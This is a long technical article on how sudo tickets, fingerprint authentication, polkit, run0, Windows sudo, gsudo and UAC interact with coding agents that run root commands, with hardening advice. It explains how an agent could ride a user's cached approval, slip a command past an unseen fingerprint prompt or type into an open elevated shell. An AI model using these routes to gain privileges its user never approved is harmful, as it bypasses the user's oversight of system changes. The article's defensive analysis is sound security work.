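The number after `success` is how many lines PAM skips if the module succeeds. The line after the password check normally refuses everyone, so when a fingerprint matches, PAM skips both the password check and the refusal. PAM ignores any other result from the reader and moves on to the password.

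The underscore in `max_tries` may be a mistake. Drake and Nocera's code recognises only `max-tries`, so that version would have ignored the setting and allowed three tries.

Ubuntu's developers seem to have deliberately left fingerprint authentication for sudo off by default. In an Ubuntu Discourse thread about version 25.10, someone writing as "we" said they wouldn't enable it by default because of security concerns. In August 2026, UbuntuHandbook's *The PR adds Native Validity Fingerprint Sensors Support to Linux* still listed `pam-auth-update` as a separate step for commands that need root.

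On Fedora, fingerprint authentication usually covers sudo. Fedora manages PAM with authselect, which Fedora Magazine's *Authselect in Fedora Linux 40* describes as a set of profiles with optional features. Authselect's *Enable SSSD for system authentication (also for local users only)* says that the `with-fingerprint` feature turns on `pam_fprintd`. In *fingerprint reader functionality is disabled in default install, is this expected*, a developer told kalev in 2022 that the installer selects this feature if fprintd is present. kalev then found it enabled on a clean Workstation installation.

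jim-think's *Allow sudo to use fingerprint auth when laptop lid is open* (2026) notes that turning the feature off on Fedora 44 disables fingerprints for everything, not just sudo. Some machines depart from the default, such as one in Fedora Discussion's *Fingerprint authentication unavailable* whose profile lacked the feature. But a Fedora user who enrolls a finger to unlock the screen will often have enabled fingerprints for sudo too, perhaps without knowing.

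### One sudo call with a reader

Suppose Dana has enrolled a finger, the reader is on for sudo, and no ticket is valid. Dana types `sudo apt install jq`, and the call goes like this:

1. Sudo calls PAM, and PAM calls `pam_fprintd`.
2. The module finds out from fprintd whether Dana has any enrolled fingers, then reserves the reader.
3. It passes a line of text to sudo, such as "Place your finger on the fingerprint reader", and sudo prints it in the terminal.
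4. If the finger matches, sudo writes a ticket and runs `apt`.
5. If Dana does nothing, the module times out and PAM moves on to the password prompt.

Since fprintd 1.92.0, Dana can press Ctrl+C to cancel the fingerprint request and skip the wait. Before that version, a user with the laptop closed under a desk might have had to wait out the whole timeout. jim-think added a PAM line that automatically skips the fingerprint module when the lid is closed.

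An agent that supplies Dana's password through `sudo -S` also has to wait ten or thirty seconds for the fingerprint step.

### The password that waited ten seconds

Graphical programs on Linux usually request administrator rights through a separate service called polkit, which also uses PAM. In April 2026, shaan (2026) described a problem with the polkit dialog on Fedora 43 with the KDE desktop. After shaan typed a password, the field went grey and nothing happened until shaan touched the reader or cancelled. Sudo in a terminal didn't have this problem, because Ctrl+C led to the password prompt.

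A reply pointed to a bug report with a log from Ubuntu 26.04 and polkit 127. The fingerprint service started at 16:19:16. The user submitted the correct password almost immediately, but the root session didn't open until 16:19:26. The log shows that the password module authenticated the user, so the password had gone unprocessed until the fingerprint module timed out. The timeout in the Launchpad list is also ten seconds, which may well explain the delay.

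Harald Sitter, a KDE developer, explained in January 2025 that PAM runs its modules one after another, so a fingerprint module at the top of the list has to finish before the password module starts. freedesktop's manual describes the same limitation and leaves the solution to applications, which can run separate PAM checks at the same time, as GNOME's login screen does.

The delay can also make a request fail. *Cannot elevate using polkit-kde by password when a fingerprint has been configured* (livechatter, 2025) describes a wait of about 20 seconds before the dialog closed, after which KDE's file manager reported that it had received no reply. An agent's harness with a short time limit could time out in the same way, even though Dana had typed the right password.

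ArchWiki's *fprint* suggests asking for the password first, so that pressing Enter on an empty field moves on to the fingerprint check. It also lists an unofficial module, `pam-fprint-grosshack`, that waits for both at the same time and accepts either.

### What Dana sees when an agent calls sudo

macOS opens a dialog for a fingerprint request, wherever the command is running. On Linux, the fingerprint module only passes its prompt to sudo. In Drake and Nocera's version, the reader is already waiting for a finger when the module passes the prompt, and the module doesn't check whether the prompt reached anyone.

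The next table applies this to the ways a harness can start a command. It assumes the original sudo, no valid ticket and no askpass helper. The row for a command without a terminal is inferred from how sudo normally prints messages and has not been tested with an agent.

| Where the agent's command runs | Where the request appears | If nobody touches the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's terminal session | in Dana's terminal, though the agent's interface may draw over it | sudo prompts for a password there |
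| a new session with no terminal | in the output that the harness captures | sudo stops with an error |
| a new pseudo-terminal | in that terminal, if the harness displays it | sudo prompts for a password there |

The fingerprint reader can be waiting for a touch while Dana sees no prompt. A harness that captures output may show it only when the command ends, or pass it to the model without showing it to Dana. If Dana touches the reader while it is waiting, the detached command runs as root.

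Dana also has no dialog to cancel. An unexpected dialog on the Mac at least shows that some program is requesting root access, but a silent request on Linux leaves no sign until it succeeds or fails. With an unlimited timeout, the request could wait until the harness stops the command.

Drake and Nocera's module stops immediately if it can't reserve the reader, and PAM moves on to the next authentication method. So if a detached agent is already waiting for a fingerprint when Dana runs sudo in another window, Dana should get a password prompt instead of the usual fingerprint request. That prompt is the one clue that the agent is waiting, but someone who touches the reader out of habit before reading the screen will already have approved the agent's command.

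### The dispute over who should fix it

Yaron Shahrabani, a translator and software engineer, reported this weakness publicly in May 2024. A script could call sudo in the background, and a touch the user meant for something else would approve it. Shahrabani said that on macOS, by contrast, the fingerprint doesn't work if the dialog has lost focus.

The developers of fprintd accepted the description but denied that their software was at fault. Trevisan (2024), in *Security vulnerability in fprintd*, replied that sudo can get the user's attention only through a terminal prompt. Because graphical dialogs do have a way to get it, Trevisan argued, administrators and distributions should decide whether to allow fingerprints outside them. Shahrabani reports that Miller, who maintains sudo, understood the concern but would need a similar way to get the user's attention in order to fix it.

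In *CVE-2024-37408 fprintd*, a Red Hat bug report opened by Keshri (2024), fprintd developer Benjamin Berg recommended allowing fingerprints for polkit and graphical login but not for sudo or text consoles. Red Hat closed the report as not a bug. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-37408* (2024) rates the weakness's severity 7.3 out of 10 but marks fprintd as not affected, because the security team considers the weakness a limitation of command-line programs that use PAM.

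Unlike Berg, ArchWiki also warns against using fingerprints for polkit. Trevisan's point about dialogs seems the better guide, at least on a desktop where the dialog appears.

The developers are probably right that a PAM module can't solve this alone. But Trevisan also replied that this was a policy decision Shahrabani had made by turning the feature on. That is true on Ubuntu, Shahrabani's example, though on Fedora the installer usually turns the feature on. jim-think uses fingerprints only for sudo, which is the exact opposite of what Berg advised.

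The problem remains unfixed because each project attributes it to a fault elsewhere. Coding agents make the problem more likely to matter, because background sudo calls used to be unusual on a laptop, but an agent may now make several in an afternoon.

### Remote sessions

As on the Mac, a fingerprint doesn't work over SSH, so requesting one there only wastes time. Red Hat's 2009 report *Enabling fingerprint reader prevents remote sudo access* describes sudo on a ThinkPad making such a request. The fingerprint module already skipped the request for hosts known to be remote, but it relied on the calling program to supply the host name, and sudo evidently hadn't.

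*fprintd 1.90.1* (Nocera, 2020) announced a better check for remote logins. The module uses systemd, which manages services and logins on most Linux systems, to check whether the login is remote. An agent working over SSH should therefore go straight to the password step.

tmux can probably confuse this check. If Dana starts tmux at the desk and reconnects to it over SSH from home, its shells still belong to the local login. A sudo call from an agent in tmux would then wait for a finger on a laptop in an empty office.

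### How far a fingerprint proves identity

Some people in the Ubuntu Discourse thread objected to treating a fingerprint like a password. One called it a user ID, since its owner can't change it after someone copies it. Another replied that it is still authentication, based on the body instead of memory. ArchWiki recommends keeping a password as a backup.

Most fingerprint readers can't safely store a secret, as one reply explains, so they can report a match but can't unlock encrypted data. According to the Debian Wiki, this is why someone who logs in with a fingerprint normally still has to type their password to open the desktop's store of saved passwords.

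The security of fingerprint authentication also depends on who can enrol a finger. Since version 1.90.4, fprintd has required authentication before adding a fingerprint, which prevents a passer-by from adding their own at an unlocked laptop. ArchWiki still says that any user can enrol a fingerprint without a password, but this looks out of date.

The fprintd 1.90.x releases of late 2020 fixed several security problems, including a possible authentication bypass in the PAM module. Berg (2020), in *Recent series of 1.90.x updates and regressions*, wrote that this took a major rewrite and admitted that it had let in new faults, one of which crashed the module on machines without a reader. The fixes were to fprintd's own code, so they didn't change where sudo prints its request.

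### Polkit's approvals and run0

Berg also suggested running commands as root with `pkexec`, polkit's counterpart to sudo. Polkit decides whether a program may perform an action, such as changing a system setting. Some actions require authentication every time. Others have the rule `auth_admin_keep`, which lets an administrator authenticate once and keeps the approval for a short time, normally five minutes.

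| | Sudo's ticket, by default | Polkit's kept approval |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | any command the user's rules allow | one kind of action |
| What it belongs to | a terminal session | the process that made the request |
| When it expires | 5 or 15 minutes after the last use | about 5 minutes after the approval |

If Dana approves a change in the settings program, that program can make the same kind of change again a few minutes later without a new approval. An agent is a different process, so it needs its own approval, even if it runs in the same login session. Repeated use doesn't extend an approval, so an agent can't keep one active all day.

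`sudo` and `pkexec` don't share approvals. The steps in the KDE bug report include running `sudo -k` before a `pkexec` command "to clear any cached credentials", but `sudo -k` cancels a sudo ticket, which `pkexec` never uses.

By default, `pkexec` doesn't keep approvals. If an administrator changes this, an approval is tied to the shell or other process that started `pkexec`, much like a sudo ticket of the `ppid` type. The approval also covers any program run through `pkexec`, because polkit treats them all as the same action.

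In the KDE log, the user started `pkexec` in a terminal but the request went to the desktop's dialog, which is why Berg preferred this route. A detached agent that calls `pkexec` should also bring up a window, which normally shows the name of the program the agent is trying to run.

systemd has its own replacement for sudo, `run0`, introduced with version 256 in June 2024. It asks systemd to start the command as a temporary service, and polkit checks whether the user may do that. The rule allows polkit to keep the approval, but each `run0` call is a new process, so an agent that runs six commands this way should need six approvals. As with sudo, one approval for a root shell covers everything typed in it.

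The `no_new_privs` flag stops sudo in Codex's Linux sandbox but not `run0`, which doesn't rely on the set-user-ID bit. To stop `run0`, the sandbox also has to block access to systemd. Without a desktop, both `run0` and `pkexec` fall back to a text prompt in the terminal, where a fingerprint request is as easy to miss as one from sudo.

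## Sudo on Windows: a prompt for each elevation, and a shared console

Windows has its own sudo command, which keeps no record of past approvals. Under the usual settings, each call opens an on-screen prompt, whether Dana or an agent made it. An agent may still benefit from Dana's approval, but only while the approved command is running, and mainly when that command shares a console (the Windows counterpart of a Unix terminal) with the agent.

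### One account with two sets of rights

On Linux or a Mac, sudo normally runs a command as another user, root, whereas on Windows an administrator such as Dana usually keeps the same account and gets more rights. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), written from inside Microsoft, explains that when an administrator signs in, Windows creates two access tokens, which are records of what a process may do. One carries full rights. The other is restricted, and Windows uses the Administrators group membership in it only to deny access.

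Dana's shell, editor and agent normally run with the restricted token. To install a program for the whole machine, Dana needs a process with the full token. Starting such a process is called "elevation" on Windows, and User Account Control (UAC) prompts Dana to approve it. UAC acts before Windows creates the elevated process and doesn't check what the process does later.

The prompt normally shows an administrator Yes and No buttons and requires no password. Clicking Yes is decent evidence that somebody is at the machine, but anyone who sits down at Dana's unlocked laptop can click it.

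From an account without administrator rights, UAC requires an administrator's name and password instead, and requires them again for the next elevated task. Microsoft's *Outdated cached credentials are used when you run an elevated task* mentions a local copy of those credentials. Windows uses this copy to check what the user types, so unlike a ticket, it doesn't let the user skip entering the credentials.

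### What the UAC setting does to the prompt

The documentation for gsudo, an independent sudo for Windows by Gerardo Grignoli, lists the four levels to which users can set UAC. The table shows what each level means for an administrator who runs Microsoft's sudo from an ordinary console.

| UAC setting | What happens after the sudo call |
|---|---|
| Always notify | a prompt on the secure desktop |
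| Notify only when apps try to change settings (default) | a prompt on the secure desktop |
| The same, without the secure desktop | a prompt among the other windows |
| Never notify | no prompt; the command starts with full rights |

The secure desktop is a separate screen that ordinary programs can't reach, so an agent that controls the mouse can't click Yes there. Sudo behaves the same at the top two levels, which differ for some of Windows' own programs that elevate without a prompt under the default.

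"Never notify" has much the same effect as a Unix NOPASSWD rule that covers every command. An agent on such a machine can elevate any command, and Dana may have chosen the setting years before installing an agent.

Microsoft doesn't promise that the other levels will stop a program designed to bypass them. gsudo's documentation quotes the company as saying that elevation on the user's own desktop "isn't a security boundary", and Grignoli concludes that UAC mostly protects people from their own mistakes. That protection is modest against malware but more useful with coding agents, because many of the harmful commands an agent issues will be mistakes, and an agent that has made a mistake isn't trying to get around the prompt.

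### A new approval for each call

Microsoft's *Introducing Sudo for Windows!* announced the command on 7 February 2024 as part of a test version of Windows 11 (build 26052). It is off until the user turns it on in the developer settings. Microsoft's *Sudo for Windows*, the command's documentation, says that it can elevate only through UAC and can't yet run a command as another user, as `sudo -u postgres` does, though that is planned.

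Neither document describes any way to reuse an approval. In gsudo's comparison of the two Windows tools, the entry for fewer UAC prompts lists a credentials cache for gsudo and "No" for Microsoft's sudo. *Add Administrator Protection Compatibility with Windows Hello Authentication*, a change magliocchetti proposed in October 2025, outlines program logic that fits this. Sudo checks whether it already has administrator rights. If it does, it runs the command directly, and if it doesn't, it goes through UAC. It never looks for an earlier approval, so a second command five seconds after the first needs a second click.

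Sudo checks for existing rights and skips the prompt if it finds them, which creates a large exception. If Dana opens a console with "Run as administrator" and starts the agent there, the agent and its commands inherit the full token. The agent can then run sudo without a prompt, though it hardly needs sudo because its commands already have full rights. According to Grignoli, people get into this position because they tire of approving commands one at a time, so they elevate a whole console and do all their work in it, including work that never needed the rights.

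When an agent triggers a prompt, Dana has to work out where it came from. Microsoft's open issues for the project in 2024 included a request to make clear "what is happening and who is requesting permissions". Identifying the source may be as hard as it is with the Touch ID dialog on a Mac, at least if the harness hasn't shown the command first.

The shared name can also mislead an agent. Microsoft says its sudo and the Unix one are entirely different applications and warns that scripts written for one may not work with the other, so the `sudo -n true` test described earlier is no use for Windows sudo. But an agent running inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux uses a Linux sudo and its tickets.

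### The three modes

Sudo for Windows has three modes, which differ in where the approved command gets its input and sends its output.

| Mode | Where the command runs | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New window (default) | a new elevated console | the new window | the new window |
| Input closed | the current console | none | the current console |
| Inline | the current console | the current console | the current console |

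With the **new window** setting, sudo opens a second console with full rights and runs the command there. This keeps the elevated command apart from everything in Dana's console, but the output of `sudo netstat -ab` appears in a window the agent's harness doesn't control, so the harness doesn't capture it. The agent may see only that the call finished and try again, which brings up another prompt.

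Microsoft said in its announcement that the new window would open in the same folder as the old one, but according to gsudo's comparison, it didn't in the first release. A commenter on the announcement called the combination of `sudo rm` and this mode "incredibly dangerous". Microsoft may well have fixed this since, but an agent that deletes files with full rights should still give their complete paths, because the folder `del *.log` runs in determines which files it deletes.

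**Input closed and inline.** In these modes the command runs in Dana's console, and it takes two copies of sudo to get it there. A call goes like this:

1. Dana types `sudo netstat -ab`, and the shell starts `sudo.exe` with ordinary rights.
2. This process has Windows start a second, elevated `sudo.exe`, and the UAC prompt appears.
3. Dana clicks Yes, and the two processes connect by remote procedure call (RPC), a way for one program to call functions in another.
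4. The ordinary process passes its console handles to the elevated one. A handle is a reference through which a process can read from the console or write to it.
5. The command runs with full rights and uses those handles, so its output appears in Dana's console.

In the input-closed mode, sudo leaves out the input handle in step 4. A command that only prints something works normally, but one that stops to ask a yes-or-no question can't get an answer. This mode is often the better compromise for an agent, since the harness can read the result and many commands have an option that answers the question in advance.

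Inline mode passes both input and output, and comes closest to sudo on Unix. It also lets a command take input from another program. In gsudo's example, `echo md SomeFolder | sudo cmd` sends `md SomeFolder` to an elevated command interpreter, which creates the folder. Dana approves `cmd`, which then runs whatever commands are piped to it.

Changing the mode from the command line requires an elevated console, so an agent with ordinary rights can't switch Dana from new window to inline that way. *Configure the behavior of the sudo command*, a Windows policy, also lets an administrator set the most permissive mode allowed or disable sudo altogether, and users can still choose a stricter mode. But an agent that gets one elevated command approved could use it to change these settings for later commands.

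### An elevated process in the agent's console

Microsoft warned about the two modes that share a console: "It is possible that a medium integrity process can drive the elevated process." Integrity levels rank how far Windows trusts a process. Ordinary programs run at medium and elevated ones at high, and Windows normally keeps lower-level processes from controlling higher-level ones. According to the current documentation, an ordinary process in the same console as an elevated process running in inline mode can send it input or read what it prints.

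In 2002 Chris Paget described how one program could take control of a more privileged program in the same session through the messages that Windows programs exchange. Microsoft responded in Windows Vista with UAC and rules that isolate elevated programs. Grignoli supposes that this is why Microsoft took so long to add sudo to Windows, since a command that joins an ordinary console to an elevated process works against that isolation.

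Suppose Dana has set sudo to inline and is working in a console where an agent also runs commands. Dana types `sudo powershell` to fix a driver, clicks Yes at the UAC prompt, and gets a PowerShell prompt with administrator rights. Ten minutes later that shell is still open, and anything that reaches the console's input can reach it, including text from the agent or from a program the agent started. UAC doesn't prompt again, because the elevated process already exists.

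This can go wrong even if the agent isn't hostile. If it types into a shared console and mistakes the elevated shell for the ordinary one, its next cleanup command runs with full administrator rights.

On Unix, once Dana has approved a command, the agent can use the ticket to start a new root command. On Windows, a new command would bring up a new prompt, but the agent can send input to the elevated process for as long as it runs. `sudo netstat -ab` lists network connections and exits, which ends the danger. An elevated shell has no timeout and stays exposed until Dana closes it.

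Closing the input removes most of this risk, but the output remains visible in the console, and Microsoft still lists the mode among those that need care. Opening a new window avoids the shared console. A harness that runs the agent's commands in a separate console should also help, at least against input sent through the console. Dana can get most of the same benefit by never leaving an elevated shell open where an agent is working.

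### gsudo and its cache

Grignoli released gsudo in 2019, when Microsoft was declining on security grounds to make such a tool. Gsudo can run commands as other users and cache an approval.

gsudo's *Credentials Cache* describes a cache session as an elevated copy of gsudo that keeps running and accepts further requests from the process that was allowed to use it. Unix sudo instead stores a ticket, which is a small record on disk.

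There are three cache modes:

- **Explicit**, the default, brings up a UAC prompt for every command until the user runs `gsudo cache on`. That command needs a prompt of its own.
- **Auto** starts a cache session at the first approval, much as Unix sudo does.
- **Disabled** brings up a prompt every time and refuses to start a session.

A session ends after five minutes without a request, or when the allowed process exits. Like a Unix ticket, it can last all day if requests come less than five minutes apart. Users can change the five-minute limit, and a value of `-1` keeps the session open until they log off.

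By default, gsudo ties the cache to the process that called it, usually Dana's shell, so a shell in another window isn't covered. According to gsudo's security notes, the shell's child processes are covered. If Dana turns the cache on in PowerShell and then starts an agent from the same PowerShell, the agent's gsudo commands will probably run without a prompt. On Unix, a harness that gives each command a new terminal session loses access to Dana's ticket. On Windows, a new console may not cut off access to the cache, because gsudo goes by which process started which. Dana would do better to start the agent from a different window, or to run `gsudo cache off` first.

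The option `-p 0` lets any process use the cache, similar to Unix sudo's `global` ticket type. `gsudo -k` ends all cache sessions at once, whereas `sudo -k` on Unix cancels only the ticket for the current terminal session.

gsudo doesn't always tie its cache to the right process. In 2024 a user reported that Auto mode worked in PowerShell but not in MSYS2 or Cygwin, two environments that bring Unix tools to Windows. Every call there still brought up a prompt. On gsudo's issue page, Grignoli attributed this to an extra process that MSYS2 puts between the shell and the program. gsudo had tied the cache to that short-lived process instead of the shell. An agent whose harness runs commands through such an environment might get a prompt each time for the same reason.

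Grignoli acknowledges that while a cache session is active, a malicious program with ordinary rights could take over an allowed process and use it to call gsudo silently, which is why the cache is off by default. He also argues that gsudo adds little to the risk already present in UAC's default setting, and that users' real protection is their own care and their antivirus software.

The argument is fair for malware, but it doesn't apply well to agents. An agent started from the shell doesn't need to take anything over, because the cache covers it as intended. Antivirus software also has little reason to stop a legitimate program from changing a firewall rule, even if Dana never wanted the change.

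If a machine has both tools, `sudo` normally runs Microsoft's because Windows searches its folder first. gsudo 2.5.0 added a setting, `PathPrecedence`, that reverses the order. The same `sudo` command from an agent could therefore bring up a prompt on one of Dana's machines and use a cache on another. `where.exe sudo` lists the copies in the order Windows finds them.

### Four commands in five minutes

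Suppose an agent sets up a web service for testing. It installs a package, edits the hosts file, adds a firewall rule and restarts a service, calling sudo or gsudo separately for each. On Windows, UAC is at its default level, gsudo is in Auto mode, and the agent was started from the shell that holds the cache. On Unix, the agent's commands run in Dana's terminal session with the default ticket settings. Nobody has approved anything beforehand.

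| Time | Job | Microsoft sudo | gsudo, cache on | Unix sudo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | install the package | prompt | prompt | prompt |
| 10:01 | edit the hosts file | prompt | no prompt | no prompt |
| 10:03 | add the firewall rule | prompt | no prompt | no prompt |
| 10:04 | restart the service | prompt | no prompt | no prompt |
| | **Total** | **4** | **1** | **1** |

If Dana had used each tool in the same shell at 9:58, Microsoft's sudo would still need four approvals, and the other two tools would need none.

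In gsudo's Explicit mode, the number of prompts depends on when Dana turns on the cache. Turning it on before the first command results in one prompt, for the cache itself. Turning it on after the second command results in three, and never turning it on results in four.

As on the Mac, putting the jobs in one script reduces Microsoft's sudo prompts from four to one. Microsoft's sudo gives Dana more chances to refuse, but each prompt needs only a click on Yes, which is weaker evidence of who approved than the password or fingerprint that the single Unix prompt requires.

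### Administrator protection

Administrator protection, a newer Microsoft feature, strengthens the approval. It uses two separate accounts instead of one account with two tokens. Dana signs in with ordinary rights only. When a program needs administrator rights, Dana approves it through Windows Hello with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Windows then creates a full token from a hidden administrator account and gives it to that one process. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) says Windows destroys the token when the process ends, so the next task needs a new approval.

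The hidden account has a name such as `admin_dana`, no password, and its own files and settings. Under the older arrangement, Dana's ordinary and elevated programs share one profile, so an ordinary program can change a setting that an elevated one later relies on. Separate profiles prevent much of this. spoofy reported in January 2025 that, in Microsoft's tests, the feature fully or partly blocked all but one of 79 known ways around UAC. It also stops Windows' own programs from elevating silently, so users see more prompts.

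The separate profile may confuse Dana. If an agent installs a tool with full rights and the installer saves its settings for the current user, the settings could end up in `admin_dana`'s profile, where the agent's ordinary commands won't find them.

spoofy wrote that users and administrators could replace the Hello check with a plain confirmation, which would bring back the click on Yes. Approving an elevated shell with a face or fingerprint covers everything typed there, just as a click does.

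The feature reached ordinary Windows 11 machines recently. Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) announced the start of a gradual rollout for versions 24H2 and 25H2. Microsoft's *The September 2026 Windows security update is now available* (2026) reports that the September update, which installs automatically, included the same improvements. Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026), from 29 September, also lists the feature for the new annual release. It remains off by default, and Windows Server and Microsoft's cloud desktops don't have it yet.

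However, in the discussion under Brink, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, one person wrote that build 26200.9278 had turned the feature on without warning, and that Intel's graphics software then brought up prompts at login. Another found it enabled on one of two computers after the same update. A third couldn't sign in with an existing account after enabling it. A new account worked, but AMD and Logitech software brought up prompts at login where the feature was running. These are only a few reports, and Microsoft's *September 8, 2026—KB5124008 (OS Builds 26200.9445 and 26100.9445)* (2026), with known issues updated to 7 October, lists none for Administrator protection. Still, Dana shouldn't assume the feature is off without checking.

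Microsoft has also weakened its security claims. spoofy presented the feature as a strong security boundary, a term that normally commits the company to treating any bypass as a security bug. The August 2026 release note says the feature is "not classified as a formal security boundary".

Administrator protection may not work with Microsoft's own sudo either. In October 2025, magliocchetti reported that sudo failed with "Access Denied" when the feature was on, because only certain system processes may sign in to the hidden account. The proposed fix adds a background service that starts the elevated command after a Windows Hello check. Its developer called it a proof of concept and hadn't tested it by hand on a machine with Administrator protection enabled. Microsoft hadn't accepted it by June 2026. Later versions might keep a Hello approval valid for 5 to 15 minutes, much like a Unix sudo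 ticket.

The August update also includes a preview feature that lets Windows attach a tamper-protected identifier to an agent's process and pass it on to every child process. This records which processes came from an agent, information that isn't available to Unix sudo. So far, Microsoft has described using the identifier only when an agent signs in through the Windows account manager, not in the prompt that approves an elevation.

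## Hardening rules for the cache, and what they cost with an agent

Sudo on Linux and the Mac can't recognise an agent's process, so protection has to come from limiting Dana's ticket or the agent's access to sudo. Security organisations wrote rules for tickets before coding agents were common, mainly to guard against malware and people who find a computer unlocked. Keeping a separate ticket for each terminal doesn't protect against an agent in Dana's own terminal session. A timeout of zero stops the agent from reusing an approval, but Dana then has to authenticate for every root command.

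### Malware that used sudo's cache

ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, has listed sudo caching as T1548.003 since January 2020. MITRE last changed the entry, *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism*, in May 2026. It describes how malware can wait for the user to approve a sudo command and then run its own root commands without the password.

Two Mac programs weakened sudo's settings. Proton changed the line that keeps a separate ticket for each terminal, and Dok let administrators run any command without a password. Changing those settings requires root access, so both programs must already have had it, and the changes made it easier to get again.

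According to MITRE, per-terminal tickets have been the default in macOS since Sierra (2016). Without them, an approval in one window also covers malware running in the background.

The entry also lists Shai-Hulud, which tried to get root access through sudo and its configuration directory. The security guide for Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, describes it as a worm that spread through npm, the main source of JavaScript packages. It stole login tokens from developers who installed an infected package, then used the tokens to publish more infected packages. If an agent installs such a package in Dana's terminal session, the worm runs in that session, so the per-terminal default doesn't stop it from using Dana's ticket.

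### What the rules for US government Macs cover

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes security settings for US Defense Department computers. The July edition of DISA's *Apple macOS 26 (Tahoe) Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) has 160 rules, two of which limit sudo's tickets.

One hardening rule requires the ticket type `tty` and forbids `global` and `ppid`. According to DISA's *The macOS system must configure sudoers timestamp type* (2026), the rule is meant to stop an intruder who finds an unlocked Mac, or a session left open, from getting past sudo's password prompt.

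Suppose Dana runs a sudo command and goes to lunch without locking the Mac. A colleague who tries sudo in a new terminal window gets a password prompt, but in the window Dana left open, sudo finds the ticket and doesn't prompt. The rule therefore covers only part of the threat it describes, and it doesn't protect against an agent in Dana's terminal session.

DISA's *macOS 26* has other rules that protect against the colleague. It requires a password within five seconds of the screen saver starting, and requires the Mac to lock when the user removes a smart card. A locked screen keeps the colleague out of both windows, but an agent that is already running can keep running while the screen is locked.

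Forbidding `ppid` may even make the cache less safe with an agent. With `ppid`, the colleague would still get a prompt in a new window, because the new shell is a different parent process. In Dana's own window, the agent's commands would normally need their own check. So `ppid` seems to serve DISA's stated purpose equally well and separate the agent better, though it adds prompts when scripts call sudo.

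The other rule, DISA's *The macOS system must require users to reauthenticate for privilege escalation*, sets the timeout to zero. Tenable's *RHEL 9 must require reauthentication when using the "sudo" command* has the same requirement for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9. The stated reason is that users might otherwise do things they aren't authorized to do. This doesn't fit an agent well, since it runs under an authorized account. The setting still works, because it applies equally to Dana, the colleague and the agent, and it also makes the ticket type irrelevant.

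The Center for Internet Security (CIS), whose benchmarks many companies follow, comes closer to describing an agent. The security company Tenable reproduces the texts. *5.4 Ensure a Separate Timestamp Is Enabled for Each User/tty Combo*, from an older Mac benchmark, aims to keep a background process from using rights that the user obtained in a particular terminal. *5.4 Ensure the Sudo Timeout Period Is Set to Zero* mentions an unauthorized "process" alongside users and attackers.

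For Ubuntu, however, CIS accepts any timeout up to 15 minutes, according to Tenable's *5.2.6 Ensure sudo timestamp_timeout is configured*. Each sudo command restarts the timeout, so a machine can pass this rule while an agent keeps one approval active all day.

### The case for a zero timeout with a fingerprint

The sudo project's post on cached credentials mentions that many sites already disable the cache. The usual objection is that people have to type their password too often, and a fingerprint reader removes most of that typing.

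Flox's *Troubleshoot install or upgrade asking for password multiple times* describes a user who got 12 password prompts during a single upgrade of Flox, a tool for managing development environments, on a Mac. Removing two background services took three prompts each, running an uninstall script took one, removing the old package took four, and running the new installer took one. The fix was to give the timeout a value, so it had probably been zero.

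Suppose an agent runs this upgrade in Dana's terminal session, with no valid ticket at the start and no long gaps between the sudo calls. A minute later, the agent changes a firewall setting, which Dana didn't expect. Dana's password has 15 characters, so entering it takes 16 key presses including Return.

| Setting | The upgrade's 12 sudo calls | The firewall command |
|---|---|---|
| five minutes, password | 1 password, 16 key presses | runs without a check |
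| five minutes, Touch ID | 1 touch | runs without a check |
| zero, password | 12 passwords, 192 key presses | needs a 13th password |
| zero, Touch ID | 12 touches | needs a 13th touch |

With Touch ID, the zero timeout means Dana has to touch the sensor 11 more times during the upgrade, but the firewall command can't run using an old approval. That seems worthwhile, especially as few jobs need 12 checks. Homebrew installs its ordinary packages, called formulae, without sudo. Some of its casks, which are ready-made applications from other developers, need it.

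A zero timeout helps less if the harness already gives each command a new session, because the agent then can't use Dana's earlier approvals. It also helps less on Linux, where a fingerprint request may not appear on the screen. Dana has to touch the reader more often there, and any of those touches could approve a waiting command from the agent.

Government Macs can't use this combination. DISA (2026) doesn't accept Touch ID as a biometric check for federal use, because nobody has verified that it meets the required strength. DISA's *The macOS system must enforce multifactor authentication for privilege escalation* requires a smart card for sudo instead.

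To require a smart card for sudo, the PAM list has the smart card module first, marked "sufficient", then the password module, then a "required" module that always fails. With this list, sudo accepts a valid card immediately and rejects a correct password without one. An agent that has Dana's password can use it to skip the fingerprint with Touch ID, but not to skip the card. The list goes in `/etc/pam.d/sudo`, so an administrator has to restore it after every macOS update.

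### Installers, unattended jobs and approval by habit

In the text Tenable reproduces, CIS warns that organisations whose staff use sudo many times in quick succession will probably find its zero timeout "too onerous" and would do better to accept the risk.

The same text calls a root shell undesirable but, in some ways, better than a long timeout, because the shell's prompt shows that commands will run as root. That benefit depends on a person reading the prompt. If Dana opens a root shell to avoid 12 checks and an agent types into the same terminal, the agent's commands run as root for as long as the shell stays open. If a zero timeout annoys Dana into doing this, the machine is less safe than it would be with a five-minute ticket.

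**Unattended jobs** are a harder problem. *CLI Installation via Homebrew Cask Requires Sudo and so Can't be Unattended* (2023) describes a weekly update job that gets stuck because one package needs sudo. In *Invoke pacman without any sudo timeout*, mirh (2020) complained that a script could fail because its user was in the bathroom and missed the prompt. When an agent working overnight under a zero timeout reaches its first root command, it will stop or carry on without the package it needed.

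Keeping the ticket doesn't really solve this, because a five-minute ticket will expire if the agent compiles code for 20 minutes between two sudo commands. It's better to have the agent do its root work first, while Dana is there. Where that isn't possible, a NOPASSWD rule for one exact command is safer than giving the agent the password, as long as the agent can't edit the command or use it to open a shell.

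People also approve requests without reading them. Arch Linux's package builder, makepkg, requires a new check for each sudo call because it runs build scripts that may be unreviewed. In *makepkg ignoring sudo timeout*, ryan0270 (2025) objected that 20 password prompts during a bulk update are no safer than one, since "I'm not going to carefully inspect every request".

The objection is right about careful inspection, and it applies even more to a touch, which takes less effort than a password. But a check can help even if Dana doesn't read the request. It stops root commands while Dana is away, and a request that appears when Dana expects none is suspicious whatever it contains. Neither helps much during the Flox upgrade, when Dana could easily miss an extra request among 12.

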